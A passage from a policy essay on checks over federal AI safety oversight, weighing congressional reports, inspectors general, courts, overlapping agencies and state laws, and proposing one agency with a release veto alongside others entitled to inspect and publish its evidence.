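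**Reports to legislators** can include information the public can't see. Congressional intelligence committees already receive classified reports on spying, and a committee could receive the benchmark results in the same way. But individual members, especially in the minority, can only request information. The five senators asked in their August letter for an answer within 30 days. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking in October about industry's influence on the framework. A majority from the president's party may also prefer not to ask, so a statute should require regular reports to members of both parties.

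**Inspectors general** investigate federal agencies from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They can read classified records. In the Boeing case, one found weaknesses in the FAA's work that the agency itself had missed. But the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

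The White House has no inspector general, so it matters where officials make decisions about AI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An elected president is entitled to direct the executive branch, and close supervision might make the centre more responsive to voters. But informal instructions leave little trace, so if a test result changed after a conversation with the White House, the Commerce Department's inspector general would have trouble finding out why.

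Courts can order an agency to release records or stop it from exceeding its powers. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) noted that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But courts are better at stopping agencies from being too strict than from being too lax. A company that loses sales because of a government order has a clear injury to sue over, whereas a person exposed to a small extra risk of catastrophe usually can't sue. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has also presumed that judges should not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Even companies may hesitate to sue if they need the same officials' goodwill for their next release.

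Overseers with overlapping duties can catch one another's mistakes. Suppose each of three agencies has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 6.4%. If they all rely on the same test, that chance stays close to 40%.

Overlap also has drawbacks. If each agency wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and any of them can block a release, the three together will block 27% of safe models. Agencies may also duplicate tests, leave the work to one another, or fight over who is in charge. Guha and colleagues warned that a new AI super-regulator could set off such fights, because it would have to either take over powers from the many agencies that already regulate AI or coordinate with them. They noted that many people, including former officials, think the creation of the Department of Homeland Security made coordination between agencies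 worse.

The June framework risks having these drawbacks without much of the benefit. Several departments share the work, so each can blame another for a mistake, but all answer to the same president, who wants America to win the race. State governments are more independent. California did not need Washington's permission to sue over the Hugging Face attack, and New York made the overlap less burdensome by bringing its law closer to California's. A federal law that overrode state rules would spare developers some paperwork, but would remove overseers that the president does not control.

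Legislators can avoid much of the delay by giving one agency the power to block a release and several others the right to inspect the evidence behind its decisions and publish what they find. The other agencies can't hold up a safe model because they have no veto, but they can still expose a decision that the first agency would rather not explain.
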